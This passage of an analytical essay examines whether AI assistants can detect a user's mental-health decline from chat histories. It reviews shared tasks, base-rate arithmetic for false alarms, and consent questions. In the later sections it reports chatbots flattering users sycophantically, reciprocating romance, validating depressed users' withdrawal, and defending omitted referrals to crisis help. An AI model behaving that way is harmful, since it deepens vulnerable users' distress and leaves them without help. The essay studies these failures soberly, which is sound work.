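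Two master's students in clinical psychology produced the reference ratings. On the 23 posts that both rated, the intraclass correlation was 0.79, so about a fifth of the variance came from differences between the readers and other error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error is 2 × √0.21, or about 0.9 points per post. Averaging ten posts would reduce this to 0.3, provided the errors are independent. Ratings of this quality could therefore support a control chart, but a single conversation would not be enough for a judgement.

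The CLPsych shared task returned to moments of change in 2026. *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems first identify healthy and unhealthy states in each post and rate how strongly each is present. They then look for switches and escalations, and finally summarise the course of each change.

This design allows a rough comparison of scoring and judging. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, report the organisers' three reference systems alongside their own:

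| System | Average F1 for moments of change |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), asked directly | 0.272 |
| The same model labels each post, and a fixed rule turns the labels into well-being scores and finds changes | 0.365 |
| TempoFormer, a model built to take account of time between posts and trained on this task | 0.572 |
| Best system of Ziaei Bideh and colleagues | 0.572 |

The small model worked better for measuring posts than for judging change. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues also separated these steps. They used larger language models to label and rate each post, then trained two conventional classifiers on the results, one for switches and one for escalations. Their system tied with the best reference system and came fourth in the competition. But the test set had only ten users, so small differences between systems mean little.

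Escalations were again easier to find than switches. F1 for escalations rose from 0.585 to 0.714 in the team's final version, largely because the classifier could now use posts written after the one it was labelling. That works for studying old timelines, but an assistant following someone in real time would have to wait for those later messages.

The team's ratings were still crude, with a typical error of about one point on a five-point scale for how strongly a state was present, compared with 1.4 for the organisers' reference system. A model that always rates one person too low does little harm, because the same bias affects that person's baseline. Errors that vary from week to week are worse, because they can look like changes in mood on a chart.

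The team also tried having a model summarise each post and then summarise the summaries. Consistency with the experts' summaries fell to 0.72, from 0.80 when the model read the posts together, probably because the short summaries dropped details that showed how one post differed from the next. Adding predicted labels to the full posts raised consistency to 0.82. Scoring and judging may therefore work best together, with a model that sees both the scores and the original words.

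A model's judgment also depends on how much of the history it sees. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model judge, from two consecutive posts, whether a switch or an escalation occurs at the second. Two posts suit the detection of a switch, but in the invented timeline the escalation becomes clear only when messages 5 to 8 are read together. A request for help with an email followed by a complaint about poor sleep hardly looks alarming.

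### Training a model to use the history

*LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make general language models better at judging a history directly. The method trains a model on progressively harder tasks, from counselling dialogues to changes of opinion on Twitter and finally the TalkLife timelines. It also gives the model explicit information about the order of the posts. In tests, the model received up to three worked examples before labelling a new timeline.

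With three examples, the training raised the average F1 of five models on TalkLife from 0.19 to 0.32. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 0.30 to 0.38, but its F1 on Reddit timelines not used in the training rose only from 0.39 to 0.40.

These are low scores for 2026. On TalkLife, the best sequence model from 2022 averaged 0.58 with the "no change" label included and 0.41 without it, so LiFT's best result is lower either way. The comparison is imperfect because the 2022 model was tested on all 500 timelines and LiFT on 100. Even so, a small model trained for this one job still seems to outperform much larger general ones.

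The low scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest language models could do on the same timelines. LiFT used open models that are far weaker than the best commercial systems of late 2026, and Ziaei Bideh and colleagues avoided commercial systems to keep the posts confidential.

### Long conversations

A study of a related task did include commercial models, with much better results. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, had clinicians validate 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not. They inserted the statements into psychotherapy and synthetic transcripts after 0 to 200 speaker turns. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether suicidal thoughts were present.

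The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Every family of models got worse as the conversations grew longer. Larger and newer models did better overall, but they also declined. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians at 200 turns.

The researchers tested twelve of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The drop in performance depended on the conversation's content, not just its length, and was largest in adversarial conversations. Repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts and recovered 89% of the loss. In the adversarial condition, it raised F1 by a median of 0.08 and recovered only 38%. These medians imply losses in F1 of very roughly 0.13 and 0.21, respectively.

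Part of the problem, then, was apparently that the models stopped following their instructions, which is easy to fix. Scoring each conversation separately fixes it, because the model gets its instructions again each time. A model that judges a whole history has to process its full length, and Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

A model that is good at finding suicidal statements may still fail to recognise a decline. A suicidal statement appears in a single passage, however much text surrounds it. Someone in decline may never write an alarming sentence, and the evidence may lie in how their ordinary messages changed between June and September.

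### From a reader's label to an illness

The models in the moments-of-change research are trained to reproduce annotators' labels, and the annotators didn't know what happened to the people afterwards. The three TalkLife annotators had degrees in the humanities and spent about five minutes on each timeline. The students who annotated the 2025 data had clinical training and supervision, but they too had only the posts. A system could reproduce the labels perfectly and still be useless for predicting depression if the changes that annotators notice are mostly temporary.

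The scores look better than they would elsewhere because of how the posts were chosen. Tsakalidis and colleagues picked timelines around changes in posting frequency, and nearly 11% of the posts belonged to an escalation. Their best model found 46% of those posts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others, so 57% of its flags were right. If only 1% of someone's messages to an assistant belonged to an escalation, about one flag in ten would be right at the same error rates. Some of those correct flags would be for people who were feeling happier, because an escalation can also be an improvement in mood.

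People also write differently on a support forum than to an assistant. They go to TalkLife to talk about how they feel, whereas someone who asks an assistant for recipes and help with emails may mention their mood once a month. A model trained on the forum has learned a gloomy baseline that doesn't apply to the assistant's users. Tsakalidis and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that their method can detect only changes people choose to write about.

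Some earlier studies connected writing with later events. Tsakalidis and colleagues cite Guntuku and others, who found that people's language on Facebook became more depressed and less informal before they visited an emergency department. De Choudhury and others tried to predict which users of ordinary forums would later post in a suicide support forum. Both studies rightly used outcomes from outside the labelled text, but neither outcome is a confirmed episode of depression.

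A convincing test would need many months of messages and independent health measures from the same people. The Dutch study of patients stopping antidepressants already had such measures, and a similar study could also collect participants' chats. A model would label each week's messages without access to later ones. Researchers would then count how many relapses followed an escalation towards low mood, and how many people had such an escalation but stayed well.

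They should also compare the model with a simple method, such as the chart of restlessness from the Dutch study. If a model that has read months of conversation can't improve on one repeated question, the extra intrusion is hard to justify. The study would need ordinary users as well as recovering patients, and enough of them to include many who recovered after a bereavement or job loss. Knowing the cause ought to help most with these people, because their scores alone can look like a decline for weeks.

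## The view that an assistant should ask instead of infer

A language model can score months of someone's messages, and a control chart can track those scores, without the person noticing. Instead, the assistant could ask the person how they have been, as a doctor would, and treat anything it infers from the messages as at most a reason to ask.

### The case for watching

Supporters of monitoring argue that harm can build up even when no single message looks dangerous. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describes users who seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others sleep badly, withdraw from people or can't stop using the chatbot, even though none of its replies would fail a safety test. Most of these tests grade only the last message of a short scripted exchange. Morrin compares this to aiming an alcohol programme only at people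 who already have jaundice, and wants evaluators to follow whole dialogues turn by turn. The same turn-by-turn analysis could prompt a live system to mention human help earlier.

Tests by the Seattle company Mpathic support the same conclusion. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company ran six major models through 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 clinicians and each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

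*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how risk builds up within a conversation. In its test system, SIM-VAIL, one language model played a user and talked to the chatbot under test. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or playing down symptoms. Running each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations. Another model scored each turn from 1 to 10 for how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

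Concern tended to rise as the conversations went on, faster with simulated mania and psychosis than with depression. In some conversations the risk stayed low throughout. In others it climbed gradually, appeared soon after the first turn and stayed, or rose and then fell. In one loop that Weilnhammer and colleagues describe, a depressed user sounds hopeless and the chatbot calls their withdrawal understandable, so the user feels seen and withdraws further. Each of the chatbot's replies might look kind if read alone.

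This is good evidence that a single message is too small a unit for testing a chatbot, but weak evidence for monitoring users. The scores measure the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's mood. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns and none continued from another, so each covers perhaps half an hour of a process that Morrin thinks takes weeks. The simulated users were also meant to probe for failures, and some of the rise may have come from their pressing harder. All nine chatbots date from 2024 or 2025, and the newer ones mostly did better.

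In some of the deaths that prompted calls for monitoring, the users also hid little from the chatbot. Morrin cites a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Rottenberg also confided in ChatGPT. Tracking slow changes in tone might have raised concern sooner, but the users eventually stated the danger outright, and the chatbot's response was then what mattered.

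### Consent and candour

Patients in the ILIA trial, which tests relapse monitoring for schizophrenia, give informed consent before the monitoring starts and can see their own results in the app. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe probably doesn't expect it to check their mental health. They may welcome help if they become unwell but still object to a system that tracks their mental health before then.

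An assistant that infers a person's state without asking also gives them no chance to correct the inference. Morrin points out that a transcript is an unreliable guide to someone's mental state, because two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and the other highly agitated.

Monitoring may also make people less candid. According to NPR, Rottenberg told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. If she had expected it to alert someone, she might have told nobody. It is unclear how many users would hold back for this reason, but those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to. Their messages would then seem calmer than these users feel, and monitoring would work worst for them. Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

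### What an alarm is worth outside the clinic

Even users who wouldn't mind the monitoring might mind its mistakes. The antidepressant trial had some of the best results so far. In *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states*, 18 of the 26 alarms for repetitive negative thinking were right. That share depends on who was in the trial, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

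The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.82/0.42, or about 1.9, so an alarm roughly doubles the odds of a relapse. Over half of the patients in the trial relapsed, so the odds were already 22 to 19 before any alarm. If instead 1% of an assistant's users begin a decline in a given month, the odds are 1 to 99 before an alarm and about 1 to 51 after it, so only about 2% of alarms are right.

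High-arousal negative affect did better, with a likelihood ratio of 4.3, but still only 4% of alarms would be right. The ratio is also fragile, because it depends on just two false alarms among the patients who stayed well, and would have been 2.2 if there had been four.

These sums slightly understate the charts' performance, because the false alarms in the trial built up over about three months. If 3% of users begin a decline in three months, the shares rise to 6% and 12%. But that rate, 1% a month, would mean that more than one user in ten begins a decline each year, which may be too high for people who mostly want help with emails.

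The absolute number of false alarms is a separate problem. The tutorial by Smit and colleagues sets its charts for one false alarm in 370 daily scores, which is reasonable for one patient with one therapist. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If all of them had such a chart, provided a score every day and stayed well, the charts would produce about 2.4 million false alarms a day. Many people use ChatGPT less than daily, but even a tenth of that figure is 240,000 a day.

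### How rare the acute signs are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap. With 900 million users, these percentages come to 630,000 and 1.35 million people a week. When OpenAI published the estimates, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used a base of 800 million and got 560,000 and 1.2 million.

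Signs this rare are hard to detect without many false positives. Suppose a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity looks for the 0.15% of users who show them. Out of a million users, it flags 1,485 of the 1,500 who show the signs and 9,985 of those who don't, so about one flag in eight is right. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares the task to testing for a rare disease and says that useful detection means tolerating some false positives.

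The same problem affects the estimates. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two thirds of an estimate of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot, and that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

The estimates also don't measure decline. They cover one week at a time, so they can't show whether a user was well a month earlier or has felt this way for years, and they include only what people write. Depression has no category of its own, because OpenAI thought its work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute form. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends and sleeps badly, but never mentions suicide, may not appear in the figures. In the German survey of 2023, 14.8% of adults had at least moderate depressive symptoms, about a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15%.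 The two populations differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most users with depression are missing from the count.

### A question as the second stage

Asking can replace inference or follow it. In a two-stage system, a weak signal prompts only a short questionnaire, and the system takes further action only if the answers also suggest a problem.

The PHQ-8, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.86 each, has a likelihood ratio of 0.86/0.14, or 6.1. If its errors are unrelated to the chart's, the two ratios multiply. After an alarm for high-arousal negative affect and a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, the odds are

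1/99 × 4.3 × 6.1 ≈ 1 to 3.7,

which is a probability of 21%. The table applies the same calculation to 10,000 people, 100 of whom are starting to decline:

| Procedure | People sent the PHQ-8 | Declines found | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 for everyone | 10,000 | 86 | 1,386 | 6% |
| Repetitive negative thinking, chart only | 0 | 82 | 4,168 | 2% |
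| The same chart, then PHQ-8 | 4,250 | 70 | 584 | 11% |
| High-arousal negative affect, chart only | 0 | 45 | 1,042 | 4% |
| The same chart, then PHQ-8 | 1,088 | 39 | 146 | 21% |

The questionnaire removes 86% of the false alarms, but also 14% of the correct ones. Using the high-arousal chart first means that nearly nine in ten people don't need to take the questionnaire, but the two stages together miss 61 of the 100 declines. With a 3% onset over three months, the shares in the two combined rows would be 27% and 45%.

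The table rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that a model could extract an equally strong signal from messages without asking. The charts in the trial used five questionnaires a day, which is a form of asking, so a signal from messages alone may well be weaker. The second is that the chart and the PHQ-8 make independent errors, which is unlikely because someone who is grieving, or who has been under strain for years, may set off the chart and also score above 10. If the PHQ-8 wrongly flagged 30% of the high-arousal false alarms instead of 14%, the share of correct flags in the last row would fall from 21% to 11%.

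One PHQ-8 score can't show a change, so an assistant would also need an earlier score from the same person, or would have to ask whether their current state is unusual for them and rely on their memory. It would also need to ask again later, because even a more accurate first answer could not show whether the distress would last. In the earlier example of a four-day spike, the chart gave an alarm on day 2, when the person would have reported real distress if asked. Two weeks after that, the person is back at their usual level and can say so.

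### How often to ask

Weekly questions may be enough. *Ecological Momentary Assessment versus Weekly Questionnaire Assessment of Change in Depression* compared how well two ways of tracking symptoms predicted people's later functioning. People's functioning at the start and the trend in their momentary ratings of depressive symptoms together explained 47% of the variation in later functioning. Using the trend from weekly questionnaires instead explained 51%. Using both trends explained 53%, and of the two trends, only the weekly one was statistically significant. These results concern the trend over a whole study, though, and a weekly form can pick up a sudden collapse up to a week late.

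*The ILIA study* describes a full procedure built on weekly questions. Its protocol plans for 110 outpatients at eight German hospitals, half of whom will use the app for a year. Each week they report changes in ten possible warning signs. Nine are fixed: sleep, appetite, concentration, anxiety, paranoia, restlessness, energy, coping with everyday problems, and hearing voices. Each patient chooses the tenth. The form asks what has changed since the previous form. This suits sudden changes, but someone who changes only slightly each week may never notice a difference worth reporting.

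After a warning, the patient completes questionnaires twice a week for at least three weeks, and a further significant deterioration restarts the three weeks. If the patient gets no worse, the schedule returns to normal automatically. The control charts in the earlier trials had no such automatic end to an alarm. Patients can also record life events and changes in medication, which gives them and their clinician context for the scores.

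After a warning, the patient and clinician are supposed to get in touch promptly. The protocol prescribes no particular action, so they might discuss sleep habits, adjust the medication, arrange sick leave or agree that nothing needs doing. The app also emails the clinician when a patient misses two questionnaires in a row, because not responding may be a warning sign too.

Some evidence suggests this could work. A randomised trial of an earlier system, which used text messages and the same questionnaire, reported up to 60% fewer hospital admissions. The ILIA researchers suspect the true benefit is smaller and planned their trial accordingly. Their patients are far more likely to relapse than most people who use an assistant. The protocol cites a relapse rate of 27% within ten months, or about 3% a month, even among patients on antipsychotics. Each patient also has a clinician who knows them,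 whereas an assistant that gets a worrying answer may have nobody to pass it to.

### Fatigue, concealment and the effects of being asked

People tire of questionnaires, especially when they feel well and see no point in them. The two-stage design helps by saving most of the questions for people with a signal. But in the last row of the table, 1,042 of the 1,088 people who receive the PHQ-8 aren't declining. Someone who gets it after every false alarm may start entering zeros to make it go away, which would hide a real decline.

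Missing answers are also harder for an assistant to interpret than for a clinician. A patient who has agreed to fill in weekly forms and then stops gives the clinician reason to call. A ChatGPT user who stops answering may be on holiday or trying another company's assistant. If an assistant treated silence as a warning sign, as a clinic does, it would probably flag a large share of healthy users.

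People can also lie or leave things out when asked. Rottenberg's therapist presumably asked how she was, and still didn't learn that she was suicidal. Perhaps she would have answered a chatbot honestly, since she was already confiding in one. But honesty depends partly on what people think will happen next, and a user might answer differently if the result could reach her mother than if it stayed in the chat. Inferring distress from text has the same problem, because people who hide distress on a questionnaire can also leave it out of their messages.

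Asking can also change the answers. People tend to rate themselves worse at the start of a study, which Smit and Snippe call initial elevation bias. If the same bias affects a questionnaire given after an alarm, the first score will be too high. Some healthy people will then seem to be declining, and their next scores will look like a recovery that never happened. An assistant could reduce the bias by asking a few times in ordinary weeks, before any alarm, and discarding the first answers. The remaining answers would also provide the baseline that the PHQ-8 lacks.

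### What a mistake costs

Whether an alarm that is right 4% of the time is good enough depends on what follows from it. Suppose that responding to a real decline does an amount of good B, and responding to a false one does an amount of harm C. Responding is worthwhile if the probability of a real decline exceeds

C / (B + C).

The ratios below are invented for illustration, and clinicians and users might well choose others:

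| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Assumed ratio of B to C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gentler tone | Slight, but the user can't correct the mistake | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| A short question | A minute of the user's time and some irritation | 50 to 1 | 2% |
| Referral to a helpline or doctor | May seem like a brush-off, or lead people to ignore later referrals | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| A notice to a trusted contact | Someone else gets a false and private piece of information | 2 to 1 | 33% |

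On these figures, the high-arousal chart alone justifies asking the user a question but not making a referral. If the user also scores 10 or more on the PHQ-8, the two together justify suggesting a doctor, but not telling anyone else. The alarm for repetitive negative thinking barely justifies asking a question.

A gentler tone may do harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe loops in which warmth and validation reinforce what is keeping someone unwell. Reassurance comforts a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder for a while, then increases their need for more. An assistant that silently became more soothing whenever it suspected a decline could have this effect on some users, who wouldn't know why its manner had changed. Asking carries less of this risk and leaves the person free to say that nothing is wrong.

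Referrals have few downsides if the assistant makes them well. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in October on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, shows what such failures can look like. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations in which a simulated user is in crisis over suicide or self-harm, and set criteria for a good reply to each. A panel of three language models then judged the replies of 25 models against those criteria.

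The models were better at avoiding harm than at helping. With criteria weighted by importance, the median model met 94.5% of those for a harmless reply, 70.3% of those for practical routes to help and 46% of those for calming the situation. Among the replies that fully recognised the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. The strongest model missed at least one such step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

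Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% had offered no route to human help at any point, or about 2% of all recognised crises. Longer replies also scored better, partly because they had more room to meet the criteria. So the 35.3% mostly reflects replies that offered help but were vague or incomplete, which still matters to someone who needs a specific number to call.

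When Rein and colleagues told the models the criterion, the models could usually identify the reply that met it, but without that hint they preferred the one that didn't, so they seldom failed because they couldn't tell a better reply from a worse one. In 39.4% of the explanations about missed steps towards help, the models explicitly defended leaving the step out. Platformer notes that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed with one another as much as 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable. An earlier warning of decline would lead to the same kinds of replies, so better detection would do limited good unless the replies improved too.

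A phone number is easy to ignore. Johannes Heidecke, who leads work on safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer in 2025 that the company was exploring ways to let users reach a helpline or an emergency contact by pressing a button. Some systems instead end the conversation when someone mentions suicide. Morrin likens this to a therapist walking out of the room, and cites research on crisis lines in which unplanned disconnections could interrupt a caller who was calming down.

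### Telling someone else

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for the most drastic of the four responses. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects signs of serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The notice doesn't include a transcript. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always reflect what the person is going through.

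This is another two-stage system, with a human reviewer in place of the questionnaire. It responds to talk of self-harm, not to a gradual worsening of mood. Human review is feasible only because OpenAI sends so few cases to it. If the 2.4 million daily false alarms from the earlier example reached the reviewers and each took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 50,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

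The feature respects consent, but it can't help anyone who hasn't set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the feature was hard to find. A producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked by voice, ChatGPT at first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. It also said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone it detects in distress, though that is a difficult moment to choose a contact.

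Clinicians who spoke to NPR had mixed views. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may be reluctant to name a contact. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, had held focus groups with people who had lived through suicidal crises, and the participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. An assistant could also ask at that point for permission to check in every week. A refusal would carry little risk then, and the first answers could begin to show what a good week looks like for that person.

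## Whether chat histories carry enough signal

The trials of control charts and early warning signals collected their data by asking patients questions several times a day. An assistant that monitors chats without asking such questions has only what people happen to write, which is mostly about recipes, emails and code.

### 766 people and their histories

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on ordinary users in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026). In spring 2026 they recruited 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month and chatted with it about once a week or more. Participants donated their chat histories, 187,093 conversations in total, and filled in the PHQ-8. The typical participant had 106 conversations and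 had been active in 13 different months.

A small language model labelled the conversations by topic and for signs such as loneliness. Sehgal and colleagues then compared the 195 people who scored 10 or more with the 571 who scored less:

| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
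| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| "I", "me" and similar words, per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and they fit earlier research on depression and language. But they are modest, at 0.29 to 0.45 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily. Even in the group with more symptoms, about 94% of conversations were about something other than mental health.

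The researchers also tested whether a statistical model could tell from language alone which group someone belonged to. The best version, which counted words by category in the users' messages, had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.591. This means that if one person were drawn at random from each group, the model would give the higher score to the one with more symptoms 59.1% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, this would correspond to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between the groups' averages.

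At its default threshold, the model had a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.341 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.487. It therefore flagged about 95 of the 195 participants who scored 10 or more, and about 184 of the 571 who scored lower. Flagging people at random would have given a precision of 0.255, the share of participants who scored 10 or more. In a population where only 15% score that high, as in Germany in 2023, about one flag in five would be correct if the error rates stayed the same.

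Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening and doesn't justify silently checking private histories. They suggest that an assistant might mention sources of help when a user discloses much more than they usually do, but their study couldn't test this comparison with the user's own past. Participants took the PHQ-8 only once, so the study compares people with one another and can't show how a person's messages change during a decline.

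If the chat histories in the study reflected recent symptoms, the groups should differ most in the two weeks that the PHQ-8 covers. The gap in self-blame and hopelessness was 2.5 percentage points in those two weeks, compared with 1.3 over the whole history. In standard deviations, however, it was smaller (0.30 compared with 0.45), because a percentage based on a handful of conversations varies so much from person to person. The gap in first-person words was statistically significant over the whole history but not in the last two weeks. Since the groups differed over a year or more of conversations, much of the difference probably reflects how these people usually are.

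### When the conversation is about mood

Better methods and more revealing text can improve greatly on 0.591. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on conversations with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. The model used each user's first week of messages to estimate the PHQ-9 score they had reported just before starting. Its AUROC at the usual PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 was 0.88 on 422 people who weren't in the training data.

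The two results come from different kinds of text and different methods. Ash users talk about their mood and sleep because that is what the app is for, and a trained language model can pick up far more than a count of word categories. Running that model on ordinary ChatGPT histories would show how much each difference matters. All the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has a commercial interest in such monitoring.

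Even this model may be too imprecise to follow one person. Its average error was 4 points, while clinicians generally treat a change of 5 points as meaningful. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 4 points means a standard deviation of about 5. Smit and colleagues applied a rule for reliable change to weekly questionnaires. By that rule, an estimate would have to rise by 1.645 × √2 × 5, or almost 12 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true threshold could be lower, because if the model always overrates a person by the same amount, that error cancels out when comparing two of that person's estimates.

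The model also pulled its estimates towards the middle. It placed only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right category, apparently because 82% of the users it learned from scored 10 or more. It would therefore understate the change in a user who went from well to unwell. Tieleman and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs testing on changes within users before it can trigger alerts.

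### Seven conversations in two weeks

Among Sehgal's participants who had any conversations in the two weeks before the survey, the median was seven. At that rate, a ChatGPT user would have about 61 conversations in four months, and if 5.7% of them concerned mental health, that would be three or four. By comparison, Smit and colleagues collected an average of 524 sets of ratings per patient in four months.

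Dedicated apps don't necessarily solve this. McAlister, Jewell and colleagues analysed a mental health chatbot that employers offer to their staff, in *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna*. The chatbot requires users to rate their mood before each session, so every session provides a usable score. But the 5,549 users averaged only 3.44 sessions each, and a minority of heavy users probably raised that average.

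Data this sparse are close to useless for detecting early warning signals. Suppose someone's mood has an autocorrelation of 0.5 at a gap of three hours, and that the correlation halves with every further three hours. Two days contain 16 such gaps, so the correlation at two days is 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.00002. If the person becomes vulnerable and takes four times as long to recover from upsets, the correlation halves every 12 hours instead, but at two days it is still only 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

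A dramatic, fourfold slowing would raise the autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.84 between scores three hours apart, but only from 0 to 0.06 between conversations two days apart. A year of conversations every other day would provide about 180 pairs of neighbouring scores, for a standard error of about 0.07. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.06 from chance would take almost four years of such conversations, and people rarely stay close to the onset of depression for that long.

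People sometimes have several conversations in one evening, which leaves shorter gaps between conversations. But this mostly happens on evenings when something is going on, so these conversations can't show how the person recovers on ordinary days.

Variance is less affected because it doesn't depend on the gap. With seven scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 29%, so a doubling might be noticeable. However, errors in scoring the conversations also add to the variance.

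### What remains for shifts in level

Shifts in level are easier to detect because the average stays higher no matter how far apart the scores are. Suppose, as before, that single scores vary around a person's level with a standard deviation of 15 points. Scores two days apart are nearly independent, so the average of seven has a standard error of 15/√7, or about 5.7 points. Two weeks of scores would clearly show a jump from 20 to 50 but would leave a rise from 20 to 30 in doubt.

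Control charts would still detect a lasting rise, but slowly. On a chart with the usual settings, a rise of 10 points crosses the limit after about 17 single scores, or about 34 days with a score every other day. In the earlier example, which charted daily averages of five answers, the same rise crossed the limit on day 5. Collecting the recommended 50 baseline scores would take more than three months.

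These figures assume that every conversation reveals the user's mood, even one about a spreadsheet. If only conversations about mental health reveal it, a user like those in Sehgal's higher-symptom group provides one score every five weeks. The alarm for a 10-point rise would come after about 20 months, and the baseline alone would take almost five years to establish. A real system would fall between these extremes, depending on how much the time of day, length and tone of ordinary requests reveal about mood.

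### Nineteen people who wrote all day

Some users' chat histories contain enough text to track distress over time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or more than 20,000 messages per person on average. Some of these people had hundreds of conversations within months, which is enough text to score their distress several times a day.

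Logs this dense show how user and chatbot respond to each other. A language model labelled each message with any of 28 codes, such as suicidal thoughts or a claim that the chatbot was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user and played up the importance of the user's ideas.

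Even here, the researchers confirmed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in only 69 messages, about one in 5,700. They set a strict threshold for that code, so there were probably others, but a system that responds only to such statements would ignore almost everything these people wrote.

The logs can't show whether a detector would work. Moore and colleagues found participants through a support group, journalists and public appeals, and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so something went wrong in every case. Heavy users who stayed well might also have received constant flattery and had long, affectionate conversations, and the researchers warn that their codes are not unique to delusional conversations. They also had no repeated symptom scores, so nobody can check whether a change in the messages came before or after the person became unwell. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o,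 and other models may engage people differently.

### Days when people write

Unlike patients in the mood trials, chatbot users choose when to write, and their mood may influence the choice.

Suppose a fifth of someone's days are bad, and they write to an assistant on 60% of bad days and 10% of good ones. Over 100 days, they write on 12 of the 20 bad days and 8 of the 80 good ones. The chat history then covers 20 days, 60% of them bad. Based on those chats alone, the person would appear to be unhappy most of the time, even though four days in five are good.

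If the habit never changed, this would matter less. The assistant would overestimate how bad things were, but its baseline would contain the same error, and a real decline would still raise the share of bad days. The trouble comes when people write more or less readily than before:

| Situation | Bad days in 100 | Writes on bad days | Writes on good days | Days seen | Share of them bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
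| Original habit | 20 | 60% | 10% | 20 | 60% |
| Same mood, before the person began to confide | 20 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 20% |
| Same mood, after they start using the assistant for work | 20 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 20% |
| Real decline, same habit | 40 | 60% | 10% | 30 | 80% |
| Real decline, and the person withdraws | 40 | 15% | 10% | 12 | 50% |

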